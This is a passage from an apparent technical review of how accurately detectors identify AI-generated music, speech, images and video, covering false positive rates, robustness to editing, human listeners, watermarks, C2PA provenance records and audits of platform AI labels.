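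| Ircam Amplify | 39.6% | 63.6% | 41.6% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Resemble AI | 21.0% | 27.7% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 29.8% |

MP3 compression, which almost all uploads undergo, made AST miss a quarter of the synthetic tracks it had previously caught. Ircam Amplify missed more than twice as many as before. The test processed only synthetic tracks, so the results don't show whether the same steps make human music look synthetic. ResNet18 might have missed few tracks partly because it tends to flag anything unusual.

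The Deezer-style detector's miss rate was 93.6% because it looks for peaks at fixed frequencies, and changing a track's pitch or speed moves those peaks. *A Fourier Explanation* predicted this weakness. Pitch shifts also reduced an earlier Deezer network's accuracy to 1–3%.

The 93.6% figure comes from a copy of the published method that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, not from the detector Deezer runs. They state that Deezer has deployed the method, but according to the notes that accompany the published code, *AI-Music Detection* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025), it is one component of Deezer's tool. The tool has several other layers and is continually improved, so its results can "significantly differ". The benchmark therefore shows a weakness in the method, but not whether Deezer's production system shares it.

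Other designs are also vulnerable. In *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) assembled 30,000 full tracks, two thirds of them AI-generated. They found that a commercial detector failed after resampling, a routine change in how many values per second a file stores.

In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) propose a detector designed to handle changes in playback speed. Speeding up a recording multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor, so at 1.2 times the original speed, peaks at 5 and 10 kHz move to 6 and 12 kHz. On a logarithmic scale, both peaks move the same distance, and the pattern shifts without changing shape. The detector slides a learned pattern across the spectrum and uses the best match.

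The researchers, who include two of the Deezer authors, report near-perfect detection after speed changes. Their detector also estimates the size of the speed change, which would give an accused musician a specific claim to dispute. It is less robust to pitch shifts. Because the detector tries many positions, human music has more chances to match the pattern by accident, so a platform would need to measure the false positive rate on a large and varied collection of human music.

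### Unseen generators

Du and colleagues' detector, IncrementDET, keeps a separate test for each generator. A pretrained music network turns a five-second excerpt into 2,048 numbers, and each test is a weighted sum of them. The researchers introduced twelve generators one after another and measured detection before and after the detector learned each one. They used only instrumental music and removed differences in sampling rate, loudness and length that could have revealed a clip's source.

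At a 5% false positive rate, IncrementDET detected an average of 57.2% of a generator's tracks before it had learned that generator. SpecTTTra detected at most 27.4%, even when the researchers retrained it after each new generator arrived. After learning all twelve generators from 300 tracks each, IncrementDET detected 97.2% of their music at the same false positive rate and 90.8% at a 1% rate. SpecTTTra detected 81.4% at the 5% rate after being fully retrained on all the stored tracks.

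The averages hide large differences. In a separate experiment, the detector learned eleven generators and faced the twelfth without preparation, still at a 5% false positive rate:

| Unseen generator | Detected by IncrementDET | Detected by SpecTTTra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mustango | 100.0% | 42.0% |
| MusicGen | 99.0% | 58.0% |
| InspireMusic | 80.5% | 13.0% |
| Suno | 25.5% | 34.5% |
| DiffRhythm 1 | 14.5% | 4.5% |
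| Mureka | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 9.0% | 5.0% |

Flagging 5% of all tracks at random would detect 5% of the synthetic ones, so neither detector's training helped much with the last three generators. Suno and Mureka are commercial services with secret designs. Generators tended to be easier to detect when the detector had been trained on another generator from the same architectural family, which fits the finding that a network's structure determines some of the traces it leaves.

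The results for MusicGen also cast doubt on MUSEBENCH's more favourable figures. SpecTTTra missed only 4.3% of MusicGen tracks, with a false positive rate of 0.7%, when Liu and colleagues left MusicGen out of its training. In Du and colleagues' test, it missed 42.0% of tracks from the same version of MusicGen, despite a higher false positive rate of 5%, which should have made them easier to catch. The experiments had other differences, including the length of the excerpts and the other generators used for training. But Du and colleagues took more care to remove clues in the files, so their higher miss rate is probably the better estimate for unfamiliar uploads.

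A few examples of a new generator's music can greatly improve detection. In the eleven-generator experiment, IncrementDET detected an average of 68.0% of music from the generator left out of training. Adding 25 tracks from that generator raised the average to 93.2%. Detection reached at least 97.5% for ten of the twelve generators, but only 68.5% for DiffRhythm 1 and 57.0% for Suno, which has millions of users. Learning a generator took about ten seconds of computing, so the main delay for a platform would be noticing the new generator and collecting reliable examples.

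Updating SpecTTTra on 25 tracks was less successful. After the update, it detected 84.6% of the new generator's music, but its detection rate for the other eleven generators fell from 94.8% to 43.1%. With its separate tests, IncrementDET still detected 99.2% of the other generators' music.

### Music on television

Television adds speech, sound effects and heavy compression to music, often all at once. For *Assessing AI-Generated Music Detection in Real-World Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called BAMM from 40 hours of real broadcasts, half with AI-generated music and half with human music. They started with clean tracks and used fingerprint matching to find where television channels had played them.

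One study tested two copies of the same network, one trained on clean music alone and the other mostly on music mixed with speech. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and the detection rate *T* as 2*PT*/(*P* + *T*) and reach 1 only if both are perfect.

| Test material | F1, clean training | F1, broadcast training | AUROC, clean training | AUROC, broadcast training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
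| Clean music | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Simulated television | 0.342 | 0.661 | 0.909 | 0.926 |
| Real television | 0.186 | 0.472 | 0.707 | 0.775 |

On real television, both networks failed mostly by missing synthetic music. If they had flagged no human-made clips, their F1 scores would correspond to detection rates of about 10% and 31%.

Some of this failure comes from the threshold. On simulated television, the network trained on clean audio still scored the synthetic clip higher in 91% of human–synthetic pairs (an AUROC of 0.91), so a lower threshold would have caught many more synthetic clips with a modest increase in false positives. On real television, the figure was only 71%. The scores themselves separated synthetic from human music less well there, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

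The AI-generated tracks in BAMM were also unusually easy to detect before broadcasting, because López-Ayala and colleagues included a track only if five detectors all classified the clean version as synthetic. One of the five was the network trained on clean audio. All five were trained on music from a single version of Suno, so the results may not carry over to other generators.

The way the researchers built BAMM suggests a better approach for a platform that holds the original release. The platform can classify the clean file once, then use fingerprint matching to find the same recording in videos and broadcasts, so speech and compression don't affect the classification. Fingerprinting certainly missed some broadcasts too, but BAMM can't show how many because it contains only those the software found.

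### Human recordings that look synthetic

Producers slow down, speed up, remix and re-encode human recordings too. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector mistakes such edits for AI-generated music. They collected 311 AI versions and 311 edited versions of 95 songs from YouTube, along with the originals. They trained a spectrogram network to tell the AI versions from the edits, keeping all versions of a song in the same data split so that the network was tested only on songs it had not seen.

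The network misclassified 28% of the edited 10-second clips as AI and missed 16% of the AI-generated ones. Combining the clips of each video gave a balanced accuracy of 81%, which is poor for a network whose only task was to distinguish the two. A detector trained on clean human recordings might do even worse.

The 28% is too uncertain to use as a platform's false positive rate. The test covered only 15 songs, and clips from the same video are far from independent. Moroşanu and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't always tell whether an editor had used AI tools, so some apparent false positives may be correct. The AI group may also be mixed, since the researchers searched for terms such as "AI cover", which could return recordings of a synthetic voice over a human band.

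A neural codec can make a human recording look synthetic without any creative editing. In the codec tests in *A Fourier Explanation*, the "synthetic" music consisted of human recordings that EnCodec and other codecs had rebuilt. The detector flagged 99.81% of the EnCodec versions, which shows that it recognises the codec's traces very well. But if musicians' recordings passed through EnCodec on their way to a platform, 99.81% would be the false positive rate for those recordings.

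This problem will grow if messaging apps, recording software or online stores adopt neural codecs. Some software that separates a voice from its backing uses the same kind of stretching layer, so it could leave similar traces. A platform could reduce the risk by including rebuilt human recordings among its human examples. Its detector would then have to rely on clues other than the peaks, since human and AI music can have peaks in the same places after passing through the same codec.

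### Songs that are partly AI-generated

Many producers combine human and synthetic stems, the separate recordings of a voice or instrument that make up a song. MUSEBENCH's hybrids don't test such mixtures, because a generator produced all the sound in the final remix. *Detection of AI-Generated Stems Within Hybrid Human-AI Music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test at Deezer. The researchers took the vocals and accompaniment of 150 songs, passed one or both through EnCodec to simulate AI-generated stems, and remixed them.

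A detector trained on entirely human and entirely rebuilt tracks flagged 98.7% of songs with human vocals and "AI" accompaniment, but only 55.3% of songs with "AI" vocals and human accompaniment. Making the vocals louder or quieter moved the second figure between 12% and 89%, while the detector flagged at least 97% of songs with "AI" accompaniment at every volume. The detector examines frequencies above 5 kHz, where drums and cymbals usually drown out the voice.

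These results matter for any rule about "wholly" AI-generated music because the detector's flag depends on which part of a track is synthetic, rather than on whether the whole track is. If the detector behaved the same way with real generators, it would almost always flag a song with a human singer over a synthetic backing track, just as it would flag a song generated entirely from a prompt. It would miss about half of the songs that put a cloned voice over a live band.

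Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, replace the yes-or-no question with a proportion:

AI share = energy of the AI stems / energy of all stems

In one test, researchers took 240 songs and made every possible combination of human and rebuilt stems (the separate vocal and instrument tracks), 21,212 mixes in all. Counting rebuilt stems as AI, an ordinary detector's typical score stayed near 0.05 while the AI share was below half, then rose to about 0.97 when the share exceeded 90%. Mixes that were 40–50% AI typically scored 0.10. Rebuilt drums and guitar clearly raised the score, vocals raised it somewhat, and bass hardly affected it.

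Detectors can pick up AI parts that make up less than half of a song. Rigaud and colleagues' detector nearly always reacted to the AI accompaniment, even after they had turned it well down. The experiments used different detectors and codec settings, and the response to a mixture evidently depends on both.

When Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues trained the network on mixtures, its estimate of the AI share was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 28.9 when they read the ordinary detector's score as a percentage. However, the new network typically gave wholly human songs an AI share of 5–10%, so a platform that published its estimates would tell musicians who used no AI that a small part of their song was synthetic.

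Labelling individual stems is harder. Rigaud and colleagues first separated each song into vocals and accompaniment and ran a detector on each part. When only the accompaniment was "AI", this method wrongly flagged 94.7% of the human vocals, apparently because the separation software had spread the codec's traces across both parts. They then ran the detector on the full mix, two seconds at a time, and used the separated parts only to estimate how loud each one was at different frequencies. Combining the detector's scores with these estimates reduced the share of human vocals wrongly flagged to 26.2%.

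The 26.2% figure may be optimistic, because the separation software was trained on the same collection of songs. Rigaud and colleagues warn of a "significant amount of false positives" and want artists to have a way to object, especially when a flag could cost them money. Both hybrid studies used rebuilt human recordings and simple mixing, so results could be quite different for songs with stems from commercial generators and professional mastering.

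### The 97% listening test

People could check these detectors' results by ear if they could hear the difference between AI-generated and human-made music. According to Deezer (2026), 97% of listeners failed a blind test that was part of an eight-country survey with the polling company Ipsos. That figure is the share of people who failed, not the share of tracks they misjudged, so its meaning depends on how many tracks each person heard and how many right answers counted as a pass.

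If each person heard three tracks and had to label all three correctly, someone guessing at random would have a one-in-eight chance of passing, so 87.5% of people would fail. About 1,125 of the 9,000 participants would pass by luck, but a 97% failure rate leaves only 270. Listeners would have done worse than chance, which can't happen just because they hear no difference and guess evenly. With five tracks, 96.9% of people guessing at random would fail, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

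A tendency to assume that music is human-made could explain the three-track result. If two tracks were synthetic and listeners called each track human 80% of the time, regardless of what they heard, only 3.2% would get all three right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Requiring three correct answers also obscures partial ability, since someone who labels 70% of tracks correctly would still fail about two times in three.

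Listeners' detection rate (the share of synthetic tracks they recognised) and false positive rate (the share of human tracks they wrongly called synthetic) would be more useful than the 97%, because they could be compared directly with software's. They would also help a platform decide whether to have staff review flagged songs by listening. A reviewer who assumes that most music is human would clear most flagged tracks, whether or not the flags were correct.

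## Laboratory tests on cloned speech, images and video

Detectors of cloned speech, synthetic images and synthetic video fail in much the same way as music detectors. They score almost perfectly on the datasets researchers have used for years, and far worse on material people share. False positives are harder to compare because many speech papers report only an equal error rate (EER).

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where a detector's false positive rate equals its miss rate. An EER of 5% means that, at this threshold, the detector wrongly flags 5% of real clips and misses 5% of fakes. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. Researchers use the test's own labels to find this threshold, but a platform has to choose its threshold beforehand, so its error rates on the same clips could be very different.

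### Speech from social media

The standard test for speech detectors is ASVspoof 2019, a collection of real and synthetic speech from a public research competition. *Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector called XLSR-AASIST after training it on this collection. The detector's equal error rate (EER) was 0.22% on the collection's test clips and 32.5% on Chinese-language clips from four social media platforms.

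Training on more varied speech reduced the equal error rate (EER) on the social media clips to 17.2%. The researchers then added about 20,000 social media clips from other accounts and mixed noise and music into the older recordings, which reduced the rate to 11.6%. A detector trained only on the social media clips had an EER of 48.9% on the older ASVspoof 2019 collection, barely better than guessing.

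For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of speech in 14 languages from seven platforms. They looked for fakes of 180 public figures and paired them with real recordings of the same people. Of the 11 detectors they tested, nine had an equal error rate (EER) below 8% on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark. On the new clips, all 11 had an EER between 40% and 50%.

Li and colleagues don't publish false positive rates, but these can be calculated from their accuracy and F1 scores. If *C* is the number of fakes caught and *E* is the total number of errors, F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *E*). The accuracy gives *E*, and the equation then gives *C*. Any errors that aren't missed fakes are false positives. The last two columns below show the results of this calculation for XLSR-AASIST, which the researchers trained on one collection at a time. SpeechFake and SpoofCeleb are large recent collections.

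| Training data | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | EER, ML-ITW | False positive rate, ML-ITW | Miss rate, ML-ITW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | 49.4% | 97% | 3% |
| Fake Speech Wild | 49.5% | 36.8% | 0.7% | 92% |
| SpeechFake | 10.6% | 32.9% | 36% | 30% |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.8% | 27.7% | 2.4% | 71% |

The same network labelled nearly every clip fake after training on one collection and nearly every clip real after training on another. The equal error rates (EERs) of 49.4% and 36.8% don't show this difference. A platform using the first version would flag nearly all genuine clips as fake. The second version would rarely flag a genuine clip, but it would catch only 8% of the fakes.

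Testing a detector on a different collection from the one it was trained on can still overstate its accuracy. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, examined 39 collections and found that many took their real speech from the same few sources, mainly VCTK, LJSpeech, AISHELL and recordings from the audiobook project LibriVox. A detector can learn to recognise those sources and then appear to cope with unfamiliar speech. Only 19 of the collections report how many male and female speakers they contain, and almost none record accent or age, so researchers can't use most of them to check whether detectors wrongly flag speakers with a particular accent more often.

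### Commercial speech detectors

Commercial detectors do far better in a ranking run by Podonos, which tests them on 2,262 real and 2,262 synthetic English clips. The synthetic clips come from about 25 speech generators, including current commercial ones, and Podonos keeps the labels secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the top-ranked vendor, Neural Defend, describe the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

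Neural Defend's two models made three errors each, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate that rounds to zero. Resemble AI's best model wrongly flagged 0.7% of real clips. In the MUSEBENCH music test, however, a product from the same company wrongly flagged most human tracks. Pindrop wrongly flagged 6.2% of real speech. Hive wrongly flagged 2.4% but missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender missed only 3.6% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real clips it accepted, and it rejected 17.2% of all files.

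The low rates are less certain than they look. Two or three false flags among 2,262 real clips could occur with a true rate of about 0.3%. The real speech comes from VCTK, LJSpeech and LibriTTS, which is derived from LibriVox. Staněk and colleagues found these sources in many training collections, so detectors may recognise this speech more easily than a phone recording or a podcast. Most vendors also run their own detector, send Podonos the answers, and see their score before deciding whether to publish it.

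Nine of the 11 free, downloadable detectors were right on 48–63% of the clips, little better than guessing. New generators can't be the only reason, because several of these detectors also made many mistakes on real speech. AASIST, a widely used design, wrongly flagged 52.6% of it as AI-generated, and another detector flagged every clip in the test.

A detector's accuracy on a new generator also depends on the design of both. For *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) made 12,000 clips with three recent speech generators and found that a detector that worked on one generator could fail on another. They work for the vendor UncovAI and report near-perfect results for its product.

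### Fakes that circulated in 2024

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of speech, images and video on material people had actually encountered. It came mostly from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service that initially served journalists and fact-checkers, and from X posts that other users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 56.5 hours of audio, 45 hours of video and 1,975 images.

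Freely available detectors had a lower AUROC on the test data than on the data their developers had used, by 48% for audio, 45% for images and 50% for video. A detector whose AUROC falls by half from close to 1 performs no better than chance. The best video detector wrongly flagged 31% of real videos and missed half of the fakes. The audio detector AASIST wrongly flagged 63% of real audio, and two other detectors, one for audio and one for images, flagged almost everything.

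Retraining on part of the new collection helped with speech but hardly at all with images. AASIST's false positive rate fell to 12% and its miss rate to 24%, while every retrained image detector still wrongly flagged at least 76% of real images. Background music still made the retrained speech detectors miss many more fakes. This matters on a music or video platform, where a cloned voice will often have music behind it.

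Commercial detectors did much better. Their false positive rates in the next table are calculated from the precision and detection rates that Chandra and colleagues give. The table also includes a 2026 detector that its vendor, BitMind, tested on the same images and on 814 of the videos. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports its scores, and the false positive and miss rates for images are calculated from its accuracy and balanced accuracy. The false positive and miss rates for all the detectors are for their default settings.

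| Detector and material | AUROC | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best commercial detector in 2024, audio | 0.93 | about 7% | 16% |
| Best commercial detector in 2024, images | 0.90 | about 1% | 29% |
| BitMind in 2026, images | 0.915 | about 8% | about 18% |
| Best commercial detector in 2024, video | 0.79 | about 21% | 23% |
| BitMind in 2026, video | 0.822 | 14% | 42% |

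The audio result probably overstates the commercial detectors' accuracy. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. BitMind's evaluation doesn't cover audio.

Image detectors made little measurable progress over two years at the low false positive rates that platforms need. BitMind's detector caught 58% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. The best commercial detector of 2024 caught 71% at a false positive rate between 0.6% and 1.7%, a range that reflects rounding in the published figures. The 2024 detector may therefore have been the better choice for a platform that wanted few false accusations, despite its slightly lower AUROC.

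BitMind caught only 24% of fake videos at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if one video in 100 were fake, about four out of five flagged videos would be real. Miyachi and Uys publish this result prominently and acknowledge that public tools, including BitMind's, also caught few fakes in practice in an independent audit.

### Images and video from newer generators

The fakes in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* are now two years old. To measure how well detectors work on newer fakes, Miyachi and Uys tested a November 2025 version of their detector on output from generators missing from its training data. It had an AUROC of 0.842 on images and 0.864 on videos, which included clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Their April 2026 version, which was trained on other output from these generators, reached 0.902 and 0.936.

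They also tested the April version on about 16,000 images and 17,000 videos that people generated more than two months later for a competition run by BitMind. It detected 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos. All of this material was synthetic, so the test gives no false positive rate.

The same detector did much better on some other collections. It caught 99.9% of the fakes in GenImage, a set of images from older generators, at a false positive rate of 1%. At the same false positive rate, it caught 96–99% of the fakes among images gathered from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, compared with 58% in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. Circulation on social media alone can't explain that poor result. People sent images to TrueMedia.org because they were unsure about them, so the collection probably contains more difficult cases than a platform's ordinary uploads and may better represent the cases that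 end in a dispute.

Detectors struggle with partly synthetic images, as they do with hybrid songs. At its default threshold, BitMind's detector caught as few as 41% of images in which software had filled in only part of the picture. Its AUROC on the same images was about 0.98, which means it usually scored them higher than real pictures, but many of those scores were still below the threshold.

Ordinary processing can also make fakes harder to detect. On a large collection of swapped faces, shrinking the images to 128 pixels reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.799, and saving them as compressed JPEGs reduced it to 0.855.

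### Commercial tools on political fakes

In *Fit for Purpose?*, an independent test from Purdue University, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos of politicians and political events from social media. In September 2025, they ran nine commercial tools on the images and three on the videos. Professional annotators had labelled the items, and experts in political deepfakes had reviewed the doubtful ones.

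Most of the items were fake, so labeling everything fake would have been correct for 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine tools were more accurate than that on images, and none were on videos.

The researchers publish a miss rate under the name "false acceptance rate", though their text sometimes treats it as the rate of false accusations. They don't publish the false positive rate, but it can be calculated from the accuracy and the miss rate. The paper describes a test set with 18 real images and 27 real videos, but the published percentages fit only if there were 32 of each, so the last column uses 32.

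| Tool and material | AUROC | Miss rate | Real items wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reality Defender, images | 0.958 | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not, images | 0.950 | 12.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive, images | 0.945 | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not, videos | 0.594 | 17.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive, videos | 0.780 | 66.0% | 3 of 32 |

These tools' false positive rates are very uncertain because the tests included so few real items. One false flag among 32 real images is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. But the difference between the two video tools is too large to be explained by the small sample. AI or Not wrongly flagged more than half of the real videos, while Hive flagged few of them and missed two thirds of the fakes.

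### The four media compared

The next table puts these results beside those for music. The figures in a column come from different tests and often use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the media by how hard detection is.

| Medium | Familiar data | Unseen generators | Circulating material | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Balanced accuracy of 99.5–100% for the five best networks in MUSEBENCH | IncrementDET caught 57% on average, with 5% false positives | F1 of 0.47 at best on real television | 5.6–71.6% for the nine MUSEBENCH detectors on old uploads |
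| Speech | EER of 0.2% for XLSR-AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 | 48–63% accuracy for most free detectors in the Podonos test | EER of 40–50% for the detectors that Li and colleagues tested | 0.1–53.7% for commercial detectors in the Podonos test |
| Images | AUROC of 0.94–0.99 for free detectors on their developers' data | AUROC of 0.84 for BitMind's November 2025 version | BitMind caught 58% on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, with 1% false positives | About 8% for BitMind on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* at its default threshold |
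| Video | AUROC of 0.87–0.96 for free detectors on their developers' data | AUROC of 0.86 for BitMind's November 2025 version | BitMind caught 24% on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, with 1% false positives | 14% for BitMind on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* at its default threshold |

In every medium, results on familiar data are a poor guide to the other results in the same row. Differences in false positive rates matter just as much to an accused uploader. On the same real clips, one commercial speech detector's false positive rate can be several hundred times another's, so you can't infer much about the risk of a false flag from a platform's use of commercial software.

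### Human listeners in 2021 and 2026

Platforms often promise that a person will check the software's decisions. For speech, two rounds of an online listening game give an idea of how much that person could correct by ear. Players heard one clip at a time, decided whether it was real and then learned the answer. The first round, in 2021, had 472 players. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated the game with 1,768 people, who made 35,532 judgements on real clips and on fakes from 138 speech systems. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic speech and detectors.

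| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listeners' accuracy on fakes | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Listeners' accuracy on real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector's overall accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The listeners' false positive rate therefore rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of real recordings. However, people who call more clips fake should also catch more fakes, and these listeners didn't, so the fakes had probably become harder to recognise as well. Listeners caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial generators in 2026, compared with 75.4% of those from an older type of system.

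The real clips also came from different sources. The 2021 game used ASVspoof 2019, while the 2026 game used three other collections, one of which contains recordings of public figures from the internet. Some of those clips may sound odd. The players also chose to join a game about spotting fakes, which may make people more suspicious than they are in daily life.

Müller and Choong report only the detector's accuracy, so its false positive rate could be well above or below 5%. The detector also had an advantage over the listeners, because its developers trained it partly on public data and all the test clips came from public collections or publicly available generators. Even so, it correctly identified only 83.7% of fakes from one common type of current generator, which builds speech piece by piece as a language model builds text.

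### What reviewers can correct by ear

A reviewer as accurate as the 2026 listeners would add little to a good detector. The detector in the earlier examples catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real items. If half of all uploads are synthetic, the odds that a flagged clip is fake are 90 to 1. The listeners called fake clips real 28.8% of the time and real clips real 64.1% of the time. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, a verdict of "real" lowers the odds only to about 40 to 1, so the clip is still almost certainly fake.

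A listener's judgment matters more when the detector's flag is weak evidence. If 1% of uploads are synthetic, a flagged clip has a 48% chance of being fake. That chance falls to 29% if a listener judges the clip real and rises to 64% if the listener judges it fake. Müller and Choong suggest sending people the clips the detector is uncertain about. This calculation fits their suggestion, though neither verdict would come close to proof.

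At the same rates, reviewers would decide many appeals wrongly. In the earlier example, a service received 2,070 appeals a day, of which 450 were justified. If the appeals concerned speech and reviewers judged the clips by ear, they would uphold 288 of the justified appeals and reject the other 162. They would also uphold 467 appeals over synthetic clips, which would be most of the successful appeals.

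Practice helps a little. Players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. A platform's reviewers would rarely get even this much training, because they seldom learn whether a decision was correct.

People identify fakes better when they can investigate. Chandra and colleagues' labelling team searched for original recordings, read fact-checkers' reports and compared short clips with full-length versions. When the team's leader checked a sample of the labels, the leader and the original labeller disagreed about whether an item was real or fake for 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio and none of the images. The team could also answer "unknown", and left those items out of the collection. A platform has to decide those cases too. An unknown singer's new song, for example, has no earlier recording or news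 report to compare it with.

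## Field tests of watermarks and AI labels

A mark that a generator adds to its output can show that media is AI-generated when neither listeners nor classifiers can tell, as with an unknown singer's first song. Since 2024, several large platforms have promised to read such marks and show users a label. In 2025 and 2026, journalists and researchers posted AI-generated images and videos to see how often platforms labelled them. The platforms labelled one upload in eight in the smallest test and 61% of uploads in the most recent. Many of the unlabelled files had carried a mark that the platform could have read.

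### How SynthID works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version of SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated media. Google had by then applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames. After a generator produces a picture, a neural network called the encoder adds the watermark by adjusting the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, scores whether a picture contains the watermark, without needing the unmarked original or the prompt. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any generator. The encoder can also hide a short message, called the payload, with further details of a picture's origin.

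A simplified watermark shows why false positives can be so rare. Suppose the encoder hides a fixed sequence of 32 bits. In an unmarked file, each bit matches the sequence by chance half the time. In a marked file, assume editing has flipped each bit with 10% probability. The operator decides how many bits must match for a file to count as marked.

| Matches required | Unmarked files wrongly flagged | Damaged marks still detected |
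|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 of 32 | 0.001% | 79% |
| 24 of 32 | 0.35% | 99.7% |

Accepting 24 matches instead of 28 detects nearly all the damaged marks, but it produces more than 350 times as many false positives. SynthID's decoder is more complex, but its operator also has to choose between missing marks and raising false positives. Gowal and colleagues compared a version of SynthID with other watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the hypothetical music service with 90,000 human-made tracks a day, that rate would produce 90 false flags a day, a tenth of the classifier's 900. A stronger pattern would survive more editing at the same false positive rate, but people might notice it.

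### How a C2PA record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and companies market the records as Content Credentials. When a generator that supports the standard saves a file, it attaches statements about the file, such as which tool made it and whether AI made the content. It also computes a hash of the picture or sound, here a number that changes if anyone alters the content at all. The generator's maker uses a secret key to sign the statements and the hash together.

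Anyone who receives the file can check the signature against the maker's public certificate and compute the hash again. If the new hash differs from the signed one, the content has changed since the maker signed it. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry for each change, so the record becomes a history of the file.

Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a human-made file will almost never carry a valid record from OpenAI by accident. But Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips the record unintentionally, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that even an intact record can't prove that a picture shows a real event.

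Watermarks and C2PA records can't identify AI-generated files that never had a mark. The share of AI-generated uploads that a platform labels using these marks is the product of three shares: uploads made with tools that add marks, marks that survive until the upload, and surviving marks that the platform reads and displays. With hypothetical values of 70%, 60% and 80%, the platform would label only 34% of AI-generated uploads. If half of all uploads were AI-generated, an upload without a label would still have a 40% chance of being AI-generated, even with a false positive rate of zero.

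### Posting AI-generated files and counting the labels

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran the first large test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

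In the same month, reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) posted one video from OpenAI's Sora app to eight platforms. The file carried a C2PA record with the words "Created using Generative AI". All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which viewers had to click to open the description to see. It called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. One clip can't establish a labelling rate, but the test shows that a company's support for the standard didn't guarantee a clear AI label, since Google, Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, all sit on the C2PA steering committee.

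Indicator repeated its audit for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), using more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains many of the remaining misses. Meta's generator recorded the use of AI in ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA. LinkedIn recognised every file from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google.

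LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the files, as one would expect of a platform that can recognise files from two generators out of three. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether any one upload will be labelled. In March 2026, Pinterest would have labelled almost every picture from OpenAI's generator and almost none from Google's.

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the widest test of generators, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, because some tools made only one of the two. They posted the files on four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of 59 uploads.

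| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The September files came from more tools, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but Instagram probably did improve. In March, according to IPTC, it seemed to ignore C2PA records, and in September it labelled every file from Google and OpenAI.

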